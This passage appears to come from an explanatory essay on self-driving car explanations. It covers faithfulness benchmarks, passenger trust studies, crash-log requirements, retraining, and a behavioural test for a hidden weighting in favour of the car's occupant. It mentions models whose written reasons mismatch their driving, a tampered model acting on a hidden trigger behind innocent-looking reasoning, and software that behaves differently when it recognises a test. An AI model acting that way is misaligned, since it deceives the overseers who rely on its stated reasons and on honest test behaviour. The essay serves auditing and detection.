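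Jain and colleagues cite a study in which small changes to the camera images altered Alpamayo-R1's driving, sometimes enough to cause a collision, without changing its written reasons.

*CausalDriveBench* reports a result that seems to conflict with these. Giving Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons for the same scene did not change the trajectory. But that test used one scene, while Manalu and colleagues used several hundred, so their finding that the text has some influence is better supported.

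The benchmark's wider results suggest that investigators shouldn't rely on a driving model's answers to questions about causes. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of these questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, partly because unreadable answers counted as wrong. The general model it was built on had the top score, so training for driving seems to have made it much worse at answering. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with accuracy in predicting the car's path, although this sample is too small to rule out a moderate link.

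### Training a model to match its words

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model decides. In its example, a car changes lanes and gives a fallen tree as the reason. If the explanation is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is removed from the scene.

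Researchers trained a driving model to be more consistent by rewarding it when its scene description, reason, decision and trajectory agreed with one another. Another model, called Pinocchio, judged five links between these steps. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, all five links held in 61.4% of the outputs, compared with 43.4% after training for accurate trajectories alone. The average trajectory error rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres.

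Foutter and colleagues then used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. The new model responded properly in both its reasoning and its trajectory in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down.

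The method in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks for such mismatches while the car is driving. It could probably catch a car whose explanation is that it will yield but which doesn't slow down. It would not catch the false account of the invented swerve, because the car did move right to avoid a collision. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own method, since a model can write reasons that fit its trajectory perfectly and still choose the trajectory in some other way. Rewarding agreement between the reasons and the trajectory might even teach a model to write more convincing false explanations.

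### Whether explanations help passengers

Passengers have different needs from investigators, and an explanation that reassures them may not help them understand the car. In a 2015 driving-simulator experiment, Jeamin Koo and colleagues tested messages from a car that sometimes braked by itself. Drivers preferred messages that gave only the reason for braking, such as an obstacle ahead. They drove most safely when the messages described both the action and the reason, but these messages also made them feel worse. So people's preferences are a poor guide to which explanation is most useful.

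Those participants still had to drive, whereas Robert Kaufman and colleagues studied passengers in *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), a simulated-driving experiment with 232 people. When the car's explanations contained errors, participants felt less comfortable relying on it and rated its driving ability lower, although the driving was identical. This suggests that people judge the driving partly by the explanation. If so, a fluent but false explanation could make a badly programmed car seem better than it is.

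Asking passengers to predict what the car will do in a new situation is a good test of their understanding. With the other risks unchanged, the car would swerve whenever it put the chance of hitting the cyclist below 48%. A passenger who believed the false account of the swerve would expect it to brake whenever it had detected a cyclist in the cycle lane. The explanation might increase her trust while making her predictions worse. The AXIS figures don't show whether its explanations avoid this problem, because perceived correctness measures how correct an explanation seems.

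### What a crash log needs to contain

A spoken account might include the statement that the car braked as hard as it could. It wouldn't show whether the software gave the command 1.2 seconds before impact or 0.2 seconds before, or whether the brakes obeyed. To check this and to rerun the decision, investigators need:

- the sensor recordings, and what the software took each object to be at each moment, with its probabilities;
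- the predicted path of every road user;
- the trajectories that the planner considered, including the rejected ones, with the separate parts of each cost;
- the exact versions of the software, the network and the rules;
- the commands to the brakes and steering, and how the car responded.

In the Uber case, a record of the changing classifications let investigators work out that the software kept discarding Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions. A final summary stating that the car had detected an obstacle too late would have hidden this.

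For models such as Alpamayo, which start each trajectory from random noise, the log should also include the random seed, because the same images can lead to different paths. Manalu and colleagues used the same seed for each pair of runs they compared, and an investigator replaying a crash would need the car's seed. If the car writes reasons for its decision, the log should also show when it wrote them, because only text written before the decision could have influenced it.

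Goodall cautions that even with recorded data and extensive testing, people can have only a probabilistic understanding of how a neural network works. With a complete log, investigators can replay the actual decision exactly, but they can test only a sample of the ways the situation might have differed. Gros and colleagues add that when nobody can explain a network's decision, it is hard to account for it in court or learn from it.

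### Turning an explanation into a correction

Once engineers know that the doubled weight caused the swerve, they can reduce the weight to 1, and the car will brake in that situation. The weight also affects ordinary driving, so they would have to rerun the car's other test scenarios before releasing the change. They could instead add a rule that rejects any trajectory with more than a 10% chance of hitting a cyclist. They would then need to decide where the rule ranks and what the car should do when every trajectory breaks it.

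If the car uses a neural network that learned its behaviour, there may be no single number to change. Engineers can recreate the crash in a simulator, vary the speeds and positions, and have people score the possible actions. They then retrain the network on most of these variations and test it on the rest, because testing only on the original crash would not show whether the network had learned to protect cyclists or had memorised one scene.

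It also helps to know which earlier training cases led to the mistake. *D'BEAST* (2026) describes a way to search for them in a driving program trained on a log of past experiences. The method looks for the smallest group of bad experiences, such as crashes, whose removal would change a particular decision, and replays the whole log to check. Its tests start from decisions that the full program got right but a version without the bad experiences, or without their penalties, got wrong. The same kind of search might show that a car swerves because of a handful of simulated rear-end crashes with no cyclist present. Engineers could then add cyclists to those scenes.

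Retraining a large network would be expensive. Gros and colleagues point out that deleting the faulty examples may also disrupt other behaviour, because a network combines what it learns from all its data.

Correcting a model's factual errors may not improve the car's driving. Jain and colleagues retrained their vision-language model on its most frequent errors, and it became more accurate about traffic lights, stop lines and distant vehicles. But the benefit of the fact check fell from 2.4 points on the driving score to 1.2. The drop may be due to chance, since the first figure alone had a margin of error of more than 2 points. Still, it is a good reason to test the car's driving after a correction, as well as the model's accuracy.

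### Finding hidden self-protection

In the invented crash, the doubled weight was visible in the log. A manufacturer could hide the same preference inside a neural network, as Goodall feared, and asking the car for its reasons might not expose it. *Drive the Thoughts* cites research in which a language model that someone had tampered with acted on a hidden trigger while writing innocent-looking reasoning.

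Inspectors could find such a preference by testing what the car does. They could run the swerve in a simulator many times, moving the cyclist slightly each time, until the car switches from swerving to braking. Call the chance of hitting the cyclist at that point $p$. If the other risks are the ones in the log and $w$ is the weight on the occupant's risk, the two costs are equal there:

$$0.12w + 0.04 = 0.02w + 0.5p \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{0.5p - 0.04}{0.10}$$

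A car that counts everyone equally switches at 28%, and one that counts its occupant twice switches at 48%. The inspectors don't need to examine the inside of the network or rely on anything it writes. They should repeat the test in many kinds of crash, because one odd result could have another cause, such as poor detection of cyclists. But if the implied weight of the occupant is usually around 2, the car favours its occupant, whether or not anybody intended it to.

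The calculation depends on the inspectors' harm estimates. If the manufacturer believes that hitting the stopped car would hurt the occupant twice as much as the inspectors think, its car will look biased when it isn't. Manufacturers should therefore have to submit their harm estimates before the test. The inspectors should also keep their scenes secret and make them resemble ordinary recordings, because software can behave differently when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's did in diesel emissions tests.
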